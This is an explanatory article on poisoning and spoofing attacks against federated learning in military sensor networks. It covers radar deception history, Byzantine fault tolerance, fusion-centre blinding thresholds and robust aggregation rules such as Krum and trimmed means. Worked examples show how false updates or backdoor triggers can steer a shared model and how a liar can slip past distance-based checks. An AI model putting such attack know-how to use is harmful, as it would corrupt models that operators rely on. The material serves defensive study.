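# Data poisoning and sensor spoofing against federated learning in military sensor networks

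## How distributed military sensors train one shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and sends it back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for phones whose photographs and typed text are too private or too bulky to upload. Military researchers took it up for cameras, radars and drones, which also hold more data than their owners are able or allowed to send. An adversary can capture a device and send the server false changes, or deceive a sensor from outside so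 that an unmodified device trains on false data.

Suppose a navy and two allies want a ship classifier, a model that takes an image of a vessel and returns a class such as fishing boat, ferry, tanker or warship. Coastal camera towers, the radars of patrol ships and a few surveillance drones supply the data. Each tower, radar and drone is a node, or client. Radar images look very different from photographs, so the shared model has to accept several kinds of sensor data. Ovi, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Towards developing a data security aware federated training framework*, trained such a model to recognise objects on battlefields. They measured its memory use, training time and energy use on two small devices to show that such hardware could handle the workload.

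### Why the recordings stay where they are

Tactical links are often too slow to send all the sensor data to one data centre. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019), which deals with surveillance by allied forces, gives the example of satellite links with low speed and long delays. A model update is small by comparison. One image classifier that McMahan and colleagues tested had 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes each, an update is less than 7 megabytes, however many hours of footage the node trained on. *Compressed Model Updates for Efficient Federated Learning*, a summary from the US-British defence research programme DAIS ITA, reports that sending only 1% of the parameters could be enough for training to converge.

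The saving depends on how often the nodes have to report. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical number of rounds for phone applications at 500 to 10,000. Even at 500, a node sending the 7-megabyte update each round would upload more than 3 gigabytes, so a node with little footage would save little or nothing.

Secrecy is probably the stronger motive. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, points out that training data may reveal details of the equipment that collected them. A shared image can also reveal the camera's location. Allies face legal and political barriers too. *Federated Learning for IoUT* (2022), a survey of networked underwater sensors, lists policy, security and coalition constraints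 on sharing alongside insufficient network capacity. Ukraine has dealt with a similar problem differently. According to UNIAN's *Україна першою в світі тренуватиме ШІ для дронів*, its defence ministry lets foreign partners train drone models on annotated combat footage through a ministry platform, without direct access to the sensitive databases. One owner still holds the footage and can inspect it.

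Verma and colleagues also give a rule for when an ally gains from pooling. Let $Q_o$ be the number of examples it has on its own and $\nu_o$ the share of them that are wrong, and let $Q_n$ and $\nu_n$ be the same quantities for the pool without duplicates. Joining pays if

$$Q_n(1-\nu_n) > Q_o(1-\nu_o),$$

that is, if the pool holds more correct examples. A navy with 1,000 images, 5% of them mislabelled, has 950 good ones; a pool of 3,000 with 10% mislabelled has 2,700. The rule assumes that errors are few, and it takes no account of who chose them. A hundred ships mislabelled at random do little harm. A hundred tankers that all carry the same mark and the label "fishing boat" could teach the model a false rule.

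These reasons come mostly from research programmes and vendors. Publicly documented use is still limited to field trials. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes one that the Swedish company Scaleout Systems ran for the Swedish Air Force.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. The server first selects nodes that are reachable and have power to spare. It then sends them the current model and the program for training it. Each selected node trains the model on its own images. The server then collects and combines the updates. It may stop waiting for slower nodes once enough have reported, so a drone with a poor link may miss the round. Finally, the server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

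Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$. Node $k$ has $n_k$ labelled examples and splits them into batches of size $B$. For each batch $b$ it adjusts its copy of the parameters by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w;b).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on the batch. Its gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step in the opposite direction. The node goes through its data $E$ times and ends with its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. A camera tower with 6,000 images, batches of 50 and five passes takes 600 such steps before it sends anything. Its update is the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the server computes

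$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of nodes taking part and $n = n_1 + \dots + n_K$ is the number of examples they hold together. This is federated averaging, an average of the updates weighted by how much data each node has. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, still call it the most used way of combining updates.

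McMahan and colleagues tested averaging the parameters of separately trained networks by training two networks on different sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why each round begins by broadcasting the shared model to the nodes. The nodes take many local steps between rounds to reduce communication, and the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a version in which each node computes and reports a single gradient.

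Suppose a camera tower has 6,000 examples, a ship's radar has 3,000 and a drone has 1,000, which gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One model parameter starts at 0.50. Local training raises it by 0.02 on the tower and 0.04 on the radar, and lowers it by 0.01 on the drone. The weighted average of these changes moves the parameter to 0.523. If an adversary controls the drone and reports a change of −5 instead, the parameter drops to 0.024, even though the drone holds only a tenth of the data. The server also has no independent count of the drone's examples, so the adversary could raise the drone's weight by reporting an inflated $n_k$.

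Plain federated averaging has no safeguard against corrupted updates. McMahan and colleagues named such updates as a practical problem but placed them outside the scope of their work. Filmore's *Decentralized Defense*, an article recommending federated learning to US agencies, is too generous in crediting the method itself with safeguards that help detect and isolate a compromised participant. Protection has to come from additions such as robust aggregation, a way of combining updates that is meant to give a usable model even when some of them are false.

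Avent and colleagues distinguish training across millions of phones, most of which take part at most once, from training among about 2 to 100 known organisations or sites that take part in most rounds. One dishonest site could have an enormous effect, while one dishonest phone may have an insignificant one. A network of towers, ships and drones is closer in size to the group of sites, but its links can be as unreliable as those of phones.

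### From a radar echo to a deployed model

A patrol ship's radar picks up a trawler at night. The receiver turns the returning echo into an image, which the node stores. The image needs a label before the node can train on it. A phone that predicts the next word can use the word the person types as the label, but a radar echo doesn't come with one. An operator may enter "fishing boat", or software may copy the class from AIS, the Automatic Identification System, in which ships broadcast their identity and position by unauthenticated radio. The node then trains on the image along with its others and sends an update to the server, which averages it with updates from other nodes. After a few hundred rounds and a test, the server distributes the finished model, and a camera tower that never recorded the trawler uses it to classify the next vessel.

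An adversary can act at each of these points, and the access required differs a good deal.

| Stage | What the adversary changes | Access required | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | What reaches the antenna or lens | A transmitter or decoy in the sensor's range; no access to the node | Sensor spoofing |
| Recording and label | Stored examples or their classes | The node's storage, or the source of its labels | Data poisoning |
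| Local training and update | The parameter changes that the server receives | The node, its software or an unprotected link | Model poisoning |
| Aggregation | The shared model itself | The server | Server compromise |
| Deployed model | The input at the moment of use | A position in front of the sensor | Evasion |

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attacker controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples, and model poisoning as an attacker controlling the model and its parameters. Data poisoning can occur wherever a model learns from data. Model poisoning is most common in federated learning because participants send in pieces of the model. Distributed-computing researchers call a node that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying and colluding with others, a Byzantine node. Virginia Tech has a project on defending dispersed military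 sensor networks against such nodes.

Poisoned data always lead to an altered update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, because the attacker can write any update without having to find examples that would produce it, but they knew of no formal proof. However, many more nodes may be open to data poisoning. Capturing a radar and replacing its software is hard, but an attacker can put something false in front of it without breaking in. The resulting update still comes from genuine software on an unmodified machine.

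Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy until the ship classifier is useless. A targeted attack changes the model's output only for a few chosen inputs, for instance so that it classifies one type of missile boat as a ferry. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a backdoor. If 20 of 10,000 test images contain the trigger, a backdoor that works every time lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

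According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to put the trigger in both. Avent and colleagues describe a variant that needs no added trigger. In their example, the model learns to classify green cars as birds, so any green car acts as the trigger.

*SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of poisoning attacks and defences, finds that in published attacks, model poisoning is mainly untargeted and data poisoning is typically targeted. DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* reports an exception, a targeted backdoor that researchers planted stealthily by manipulating the model's weights.

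Evasion differs from poisoning because it deceives a trained model without changing its parameters. A decoy that makes the classifier report a ferry causes errors only at the sensors that can see it, and only while it is there. If a node stores the same scene and trains on it, the error can spread to every node that receives the shared model. The same physical act can therefore be evasion or poisoning, depending on whether the recording enters the training set. NIST describes an example from industrial control systems, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift. An adversary who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to miss a later attack. If an honest operator labels the false recording, the adversary controls the example but not its label, which NIST calls clean-label poisoning.

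An attacker who captures a node can also use it for evasion. The node receives the current model in each round it joins, so the attacker can study the parameters and search for inputs that the model gets wrong.

### A desert camera and a harbour camera

The server never sees the images, but Avent and colleagues note that methods for removing poisoned examples generally need the training data or data that resemble them. The server can inspect only a long list of parameter changes from each node, and these lists differ greatly even among honest nodes.

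A camera tower on a desert coast records small wooden boats through haze and glare, while one above a harbour records container ships, ferries and tugs at close range. Data that differ systematically between nodes are called heterogeneous, or "non-IID" in technical papers. The mix of classes differs, and the desert camera may have no tankers at all. The same class also looks different, as when a fishing boat is a dhow in one place and a steel trawler in the other. Verma and colleagues add difficulties typical of allied forces, such as cameras of unequal resolution and partners who use different names for the same thing, so that an armed coastguard cutter might be a warship in one navy's records and a police vessel in another's. The amount of data varies too, and federated averaging gives the busy harbour more weight than the quieter coast.

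Each node's training pulls the shared parameters towards its own surroundings, which is partly the aim. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, observes in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will work badly in a city, and a model that has learned from both should do better. But if one desert camera trains alongside ten harbour cameras, its legitimate update will stand out, and a server that discards outliers will lose its only evidence about desert coasts. A legitimate node's updates can also change from one week to the next, when a sandstorm comes or the fishing season opens, so its past updates are an uncertain guide to whether a new one is legitimate.

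Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that heterogeneous data make poisoning easier and weaken the usual defences, including robust aggregation. The size of these effects in a real sensor network is less clear. Avent and colleagues found that most experiments create the differences artificially, by dividing an existing dataset among simulated nodes according to its labels. This method can reproduce a camera that never sees tankers, but not haze, a cheaper lens or an ally with its own list of ship classes.

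## Before 2017: Deceived sensors and nodes that lie

Armed forces were deceiving sensors decades before anyone trained a model on sensor data, and computer scientists were studying nodes that send false messages by the early 1980s. Electronic warfare specialists dealt with the signals reaching an antenna, while computer scientists and statisticians worked on the messages sent by nodes.

### False signals and working sensors

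A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. The delay gives the distance, the antenna's direction gives the bearing, and the strength of the echo gives a rough idea of size. The echo does not prove what reflected it. On the night of 5–6 June 1944, as the Allied fleet approached Normandy, British aircraft dropped clouds of thin aluminium strips over the Channel while small boats towed reflecting balloons. German coastal radars were working properly and received real echoes, but they could not separate objects that lay close together, so the clouds merged into what looked like a large fleet heading for a different stretch of coast.

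Historians disagree about how much this achieved. Hendrix (2019), a researcher at the RAF Museum, writes that the strips convinced the Germans that another fleet was heading for Calais. Griffiths (2015), drawing on formerly classified documents, concludes that the deception operations played a major role in the success of the landings. But the visible German response was modest. The Germans sent reconnaissance planes to investigate one false fleet and met the other with searchlights and occasional gunfire.

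Deception can also make a real target look like something else. Escort ships have amplified the radar signals that reached them, so each looked as large as the aircraft carrier they were protecting. An operator can usually see that a radar is being jammed, because noise fills the display, but a deceived radar shows a plausible picture.

Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. A receiver works out its position from the time that signals from several satellites took to arrive. If false signals give it the wrong times, it calculates the wrong position. A deceived drone still takes genuine photographs, but it records the wrong location for them. Software that labels each photograph with the class of the nearest ship on AIS may then pick the wrong ship.

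AIS itself does not measure the ship. The receiver can check that a message arrived intact, but not who sent it or whether the reported position is true.

An obvious remedy is to compare sensors, since a ship on AIS should also appear on radar and camera. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, argue that deceiving several kinds of sensor at once is much harder than deceiving one. But they found that coordinated deception could still fool a basic system combining all three, for example when well-placed false AIS messages accompanied radar and camera detections of a small object such as a buoy. A system with further defensive checks reduced the loss from successful spoofing by up to 100%.

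### Traitorous generals and faulty radars

The study of dishonest nodes took its vocabulary from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Lamport later explained that he had learned from a well-known puzzle about dining philosophers how much attention a story attracts. The generals were originally Albanian, but he changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might object.

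NASA, the Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command and the Army Research Office funded "The Byzantine Generals Problem", and Lamport and colleagues used a missile defence system as one of their examples. Such a system has several computing sites so that it can survive the loss of one. The sites vote on the result, which works only if the healthy ones all start from the same data. But a faulty radar can send different readings to different sites.

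If one of three generals is a traitor, no procedure works when the generals can pass on orders only by word of mouth. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant claims that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he hears the same messages in both cases. Lamport and colleagues extended this argument to show that coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. If one of four generals is a traitor, the lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because a traitor can no longer misquote an order.

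In federated learning with an honest central server, each node reports only to the server, so it can't send contradictory updates to different parties. The remaining requirement is that a few traitors must not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan, but they observed that if the generals choose between attack and retreat by majority vote, a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither choice is clearly bad. Signatures help less here, since a captured node still holds its keys and can put a valid signature on a false update.

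Agreement also does not correct a false input. If a radar gives a meaningless reading, the procedure guarantees only that every site uses the same one. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommended several radars, as well as several computing sites, for important inputs.

### How many lying sensors blind a fusion centre

Statisticians asked how many lying sensors it takes to make a network useless. In distributed detection, each sensor decides whether a target is present and sends a yes or a no to a fusion centre, which makes the final decision. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) notes that military surveillance originally motivated this field. In 2009 Marano, Matta and Tong analysed attackers who know for certain whether the target is there. Rawat and colleagues later assumed that a lying sensor knows only its own observations. *Distributed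 Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Nadendla, Han and Varshney, 2013) describes both models.

Let an honest sensor report "yes" with probability $P_d$ when a target is present and $P_f$ when it is absent. A share $a$ of the sensors observe equally well but reverse every report. The fusion centre doesn't know which sensors these are, so the probability that any given report is a "yes" is

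$$(1-a)P_d + a(1-P_d) \quad \text{with a target, and} \quad (1-a)P_f + a(1-P_f) \quad \text{without one.}$$

The difference between the two is $(1-2a)(P_d-P_f)$. With $P_d = 0.9$, $P_f = 0.1$ and no liars, a report is "yes" 90% of the time when there is a target and 10% when there isn't. With a quarter of the sensors lying, the figures are 70% and 30%. At $a = 1/2$ both are 50%, so the fusion centre is blind and can only guess from how common targets usually are.

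Liars who know the truth do more damage, because they never help the fusion centre by making a mistake. They always report "no" when there is a target and "yes" when there is none. The two probabilities become $(1-a)P_d$ and $(1-a)P_f + a$, which are equal when

$$a = \frac{P_d - P_f}{1 + P_d - P_f}.$$

For the same sensors this is $0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) gives a general formula that leads to both results. The threshold is $D_H/(D_H + D_L)$, where $D_H$ is the difference between detection and false-alarm probabilities at honest sensors and $D_L$ is the same difference for what the liars know. The threshold is one half when the liars know as much as the honest sensors, and it reduces to the expression above when the liars have perfect knowledge ($D_L = 1$).

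The quality of the honest sensors matters a great deal in the second case.

| Honest sensors: $P_d$ and $P_f$ | Share needed if liars only reverse their own reports | Share needed if liars know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 50% | 17% |

A navy that sends a ship past an enemy's sensors knows the ship is there, so haze or rough seas could reduce the number of sensors it needs to control. Attackers who lack this knowledge can come close to it by comparing observations. If compromised sensors with a detection probability of $P_d = 0.9$ and a false-alarm probability of $P_f = 0.1$ act on the majority view of three independent observations, their detection probability rises to 0.972 and their false-alarm probability falls to 0.028. The share of sensors the attackers must control then drops from 50%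 to about 46%.

A network below the threshold can still be unsafe. If 11 sensors with the same 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities decide by majority and none of them lie, they reach the wrong decision about 3 times in 10,000. If each sensor has a one-in-four chance of being a liar that reverses its reports, they are wrong almost 8% of the time. The fusion centre could do better if it knew which sensors were lying and how often. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that the fusion centre rarely has this information and may have to use a weaker rule.

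Kailkhura and colleagues also analysed sensors that lie only part of the time. If a compromised sensor turns "no" into "yes" with probability $P_{1,0}$ and "yes" into "no" with probability $P_{0,1}$, the share of sensors that must be compromised to blind the fusion centre is $1/(P_{1,0}+P_{0,1})$. This share is smallest, at one half, when compromised sensors always lie. Attackers who control 80% of the sensors should reverse only 62.5% of their reports, which leaves the fusion centre with no information. If they always lied, most reports would be reversed, and operators who knew this could invert them.

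The best lie also depends on how common targets are. Kailkhura and colleagues looked for the strategy that lets an attacker who doesn't know the fusion rule make individual reports wrong most often. With the 0.9 and 0.1 sensors, if an empty sea is more than nine times as likely as a ship, the attacker should change "no" reports to "yes" and leave "yes" reports alone, because most "yes" reports are already false alarms.

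All these calculations assume that the sensors' observations are independent, given whether a target is present. A decoy can break this assumption. If six of ten radars pick up the same false echo, all six report the same error, but a count of compromised nodes would still be zero.

### False reports about radio spectrum

Civilian radio engineers encountered both kinds of deception in cognitive radio networks. A cognitive radio uses a licensed frequency when the licence holder is not transmitting. A single radio behind a building may miss a weak signal, so several radios share their observations. *Securing Physical-Layer Communications for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015) describes attackers outside the network who imitate the licence holder's signal and attackers inside it who falsify the shared observations.

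Zhang and colleagues distinguish two motives for false reports. A selfish radio reports that a free channel is busy, so that the others leave and it can use the channel alone. A saboteur reports that a busy channel is free, so that the others interfere with the licence holder. Encryption and authentication between transmitter and receiver offer little protection, because the licence holder's equipment doesn't exchange messages with the radios observing it. Military sensors are in much the same position, since an enemy ship detected by radar has no reason to authenticate itself.

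Majority voting works well when few nodes send false reports, which *Securing Physical-Layer Communications for Cognitive Radio Networks* treats as the typical case. That assumption is less safe in a military network of ten nodes, where three captured nodes make up 30%. Rawat and colleagues proposed that the fusion centre count how often each sensor disagrees with the final decision and exclude any sensor whose count becomes too high.

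Honest mistakes make such records hard to use. Over 100 decisions, a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time will make about 10 errors, give or take 3. A lying sensor with equally good equipment that reverses only 5% of its reports will be wrong about 14 times, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Lying this rarely also limits the damage, because the fusion centre would still get useful information even if every sensor in the network did it. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who adapt by estimating how suspicious they look, reporting truthfully until the suspicion fades and then lying again. They found that most designers of defences targeted a specific pattern of attack and neglected how well their defences would work against others.

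Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) later used spectrum falsification as a test case for federated learning. In *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, they trained shared models to detect it.

### From one bit to millions of parameters

By 2019 researchers were treating dishonest sensors and dishonest learners as related problems. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) reviews defences for both. When nodes send model updates instead of yes-or-no decisions, the problem changes in ways that the blinding threshold doesn't capture.

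Longer reports can tolerate a larger share of lying sensors when the attacker knows little. Nadendla and colleagues studied sensors that send one of $M$ symbols instead of one of two. Their attacker knows neither the truth nor how the sensors turn measurements into symbols, and can only replace each symbol with one of the others at random. If there are four symbols and a share $a$ of the sensors lie, the correct symbol arrives with probability $1-a$ and each wrong one with probability $a/3$. All four are equally likely when $a = 3/4$, so the reports then carry no information. In general this threshold is $(M-1)/M$, which is 50% for one-bit reports, 75% for two bits and 99.6% for eight.

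These figures give the share of lying nodes needed to erase all the information in the reports, but an attacker who wants to ruin a model in federated averaging only has to push the average far enough in a bad direction. One liar among ten voters can change the share of "yes" votes by at most 0.1, whereas one false update can move the average by any amount unless the server imposes a limit. This is why the captured drone in the earlier example could overwhelm the tower and the radar. An attacker who captures a node also receives the current model, and so knows far more than the attacker Nadendla and colleagues assumed.

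In detection, all the sensors report on the same fact, such as whether a ship is present. When the ship reaches port, the fusion centre can check which reports were correct. In federated learning, the right update for a node depends on that node's own data, so no later event shows what the update should have been.

A longer update also makes an attack easier to hide. In the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues tested, changing every parameter by 0.001 moves the model the same straight-line distance as changing a single parameter by 1.29. A server that checked only for large changes to individual parameters would flag the second change and miss the first. The damage can also last longer, because a false update affects later rounds, whereas a false "yes" spoils only one decision.

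## From 2017: Rules for combining updates when some are false

Federated averaging puts no limit on the influence of a single node. Suppose five radars each report a change to the same parameter. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075. The fifth sends a false value of 10. If every radar has equal weight, the server computes an average of 2.86, more than twice the largest honest value.

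An attacker who knows what the other nodes sent can choose the result exactly. Sending −4.3 makes the average 0, and sending 495.7 makes it 100. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this holds for any weighted sum that gives every node a nonzero weight, so changing the weights doesn't help. They assumed a strong attacker who can coordinate the false nodes and knows both the server's rule and every honest update.

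Research on the Byzantine generals problem suggested a different remedy, in which several machines do the same work and compare results. Blanchard and colleagues rejected it because every node would need the same data and have to repeat the heavy computation. In federated learning, the nodes would also have to share their recordings. The server therefore has to judge the updates by comparing them with each other.

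### Krum

Let $n$ now be the number of nodes, $f$ the number of liars among them and $d$ the number of parameters in the model. One simple rule is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It can withstand one liar, but two can defeat it. Suppose a sixth radar joins the first liar and sends 2.86, the average of the other five updates. The average of all six is then also 2.86. The average of a set of values always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server chooses the sixth radar's update. If the first liar had sent 1,000, the second could have got the server to choose 200.86.

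The server could instead examine every possible group of $n-f$ updates and keep the most compact one. This is more robust, but the number of groups grows exponentially. If three of ten ships send false updates, the server has to check 120 groups, and if thirty of a hundred do, it has to check about $3 \times 10^{25}$.

Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in a rule they called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. The server gives each update $V_i$ a score,

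$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $V_i$. It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With five radars and one assumed liar, each score counts two neighbours. The update 1.0 scores $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05 each, 1.3 scores 0.13 and the false 10 scores 154.9, so Krum picks 1.0.

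Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, so each score counts more neighbours than there are false updates. At least some of those neighbours must be honest updates, so a false update can't get a low score merely because other attackers sent copies of it.

The guarantee also depends on how much the honest updates vary. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ the typical distance of an honest update from it. If

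$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert,$$

then Krum's choice points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient, which is enough for training to reduce the loss. The factor $\eta$ grows with the number of liars. For ten ships it is about 4.8 with one liar and 9.1 with three, so the typical error of an honest update has to stay below 21% or 11% of the gradient's length. Larger batches help, since a batch four times as large halves the error. But the gradient shrinks as the model improves, and the error may not shrink with it. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, which doesn't guarantee a good model.

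Krum's computing time grows with the square of the number of nodes, but this matters little for ten ships. The server compares 45 pairs of updates, which takes about 75 million squared differences for the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters. The larger drawback is that Krum discards nine of the ten updates even if all the ships are honest, and the random error of one update is about three times that of an average of ten.

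Referees noticed this drawback when Blanchard and colleagues submitted *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) to NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One objected that Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" when no node sends false updates and becomes useful only once a third of the nodes do. That referee voted against the paper, but the conference accepted it.

Blanchard and colleagues also proposed averaging several of the best updates, which the server selects by running Krum, removing the winner and repeating. They mentioned an alternative that needs less computation, now called Multi-Krum, but left its proof open. It computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=4$, it gives the five radars 1.075, exactly the honest average.

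Practitioners used Multi-Krum for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They divided the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates, and calculated an upper limit on this ratio. For ten ships with one liar, the limit is 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m=9$ and 6.6 for Krum. With three liars, it is 7.8 for Multi-Krum with $m=7$ and 10.2 for Krum. Because these are only upper limits, they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in every case, but the experiments Bareilles and colleagues collected also favour it.

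### Medians and trimmed means

Krum accepts or rejects an update as a whole. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values that the nodes sent for a parameter and takes the middle one, here 1.1. The trimmed mean removes a fixed share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. With $\beta = 0.2$, the server drops 0.9 and 10 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which gives 1.13. This is slightly above the honest average because the 0.9 it dropped was an honest value.

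The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are false. If the radar that sent 1.3 is also compromised and sends 10 instead, the median is still 1.1. That is now the highest honest value, so the false values have some influence, but raising them from 10 to 10 million would not increase it. The trimmed mean has to remove at least as many values at each end as there are false ones. With $\beta=0.2$ and two false 10s, it removes only one of them, and the result is 4.03.

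Yin and colleagues also asked how much accuracy this protection costs. Let each node hold $N$ examples and let $\alpha = f/n$ be the share of liars. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}.$$

The first term comes from the liars and the second from the limited amount of data. Recruiting more ships reduces only the second term if the same share of them lie, while more images per ship reduce both. For one class of well-behaved loss functions, Yin and colleagues showed that no rule can have an error of a lower order. The median's error has an extra term of $1/N$, which matters when nodes hold few examples. However, the median doesn't require the server to estimate the number of liars, and its analysis allows extreme gradients to be more common than the trimmed-mean analysis does.

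In their main test, Yin and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits at random among ten simulated machines. One machine trained on reversed labels, with each 0 labelled as 9, each 1 as 8 and so on. Its updates had moderate values because the machine trained in the ordinary way, but on wrong labels.

| Rule | Lying machines | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 of 10 | 94.3% |
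| Average | 1 of 10 | 77.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 of 10 | 87.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 1 of 10 | 90.7% |

With one poisoned machine, plain averaging lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The trimmed mean recovered most of that loss, though it was helped by having $\beta$ set to the true share of poisoned machines. In another test, with a simpler model and two poisoned machines among 40, the median reached 87.2%, slightly better than the trimmed mean's 86.9%.

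These results are more encouraging than the theory. The proof for the median requires more nodes than parameters, so it wouldn't cover ten ships training a model with ten or more parameters. The error bound for the trimmed mean grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it is too loose to guarantee much for a large model. The tests show that both rules can work far outside the conditions of the proofs, but only against one simple kind of false label.

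Yin and colleagues also tested a version in which each machine sends only one update, which would suit ships with poor links. Each machine fully trains its own model before sending it, and the server takes the median of each parameter. When one machine in ten trained on random labels, accuracy was 89.0% with the median and 83.7% with averaging. Averaging reached 91.8% when no machine used random labels. The model was simple, with one layer of parameters. Neural networks would at least need to start training from the same initial parameters, as McMahan and colleagues had found.

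### The geometric median

The geometric median treats an update as a single point in space, as Krum does, but it need not coincide with any of the updates. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - V_i \rVert.$$

The geometric median is robust because it doesn't square the distances. An average minimises squared distances, so an update pulls it harder the further away it is. Every update pulls the geometric median equally hard, whatever its distance, so a minority of false updates can't move the result arbitrarily far. For a single parameter, the geometric median equals the ordinary median, and the five radars again get 1.1.

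With more parameters there is generally no formula for the answer, so the server approximates it step by step. Weiszfeld's algorithm, from 1937, starts with a guess, weights each update by the inverse of its distance from the guess, and takes the weighted average as the next guess. Starting from the radars' average of 2.86, the first three steps give 1.61, 1.25 and 1.22. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) brought the method to federated learning under the name RFA. It uses a smoothed version that avoids division by zero when a guess equals an update. *FedSECA* (2024) describes the computation as an obstacle to practical use, and its experiments stop it after three steps.

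In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Chen, Su and Xu had already applied the geometric median to training in which some machines send false updates. Their server sorts the machines into groups, averages the updates within each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages. The averaging reduces random error, but one false update can corrupt a whole group. If ten ships form five pairs, three ships that send false updates from different pairs corrupt a majority of the groups, although the other seven send correct ones.

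RFA lets the server give nodes different weights, which can undo the protection. A node with more than half the total weight determines the geometric median alone. The camera tower in the earlier example had a weight of 0.6, so weighting by data would make its update the result every time. A malicious node could gain the same control by overstating its number of images. Equal weights would prevent this, but would give a drone with a few hours of footage as much influence as a busy harbour camera.

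### Bulyan, and why distance becomes a weaker test

As models grow, the distance between updates becomes a weaker check on any single parameter. Suppose the honest updates to the classifier with 1,663,370 parameters each differ from their average by about 0.001 in every parameter, independently of each other. Any two of them are then about 1.82 apart, because over a million small differences add up. A liar could send the honest average with one parameter shifted by 1.29. This false update would also be about 1.82 from each honest update, so Krum could choose it, even though the shift is 1,290 times the normal variation in that parameter.

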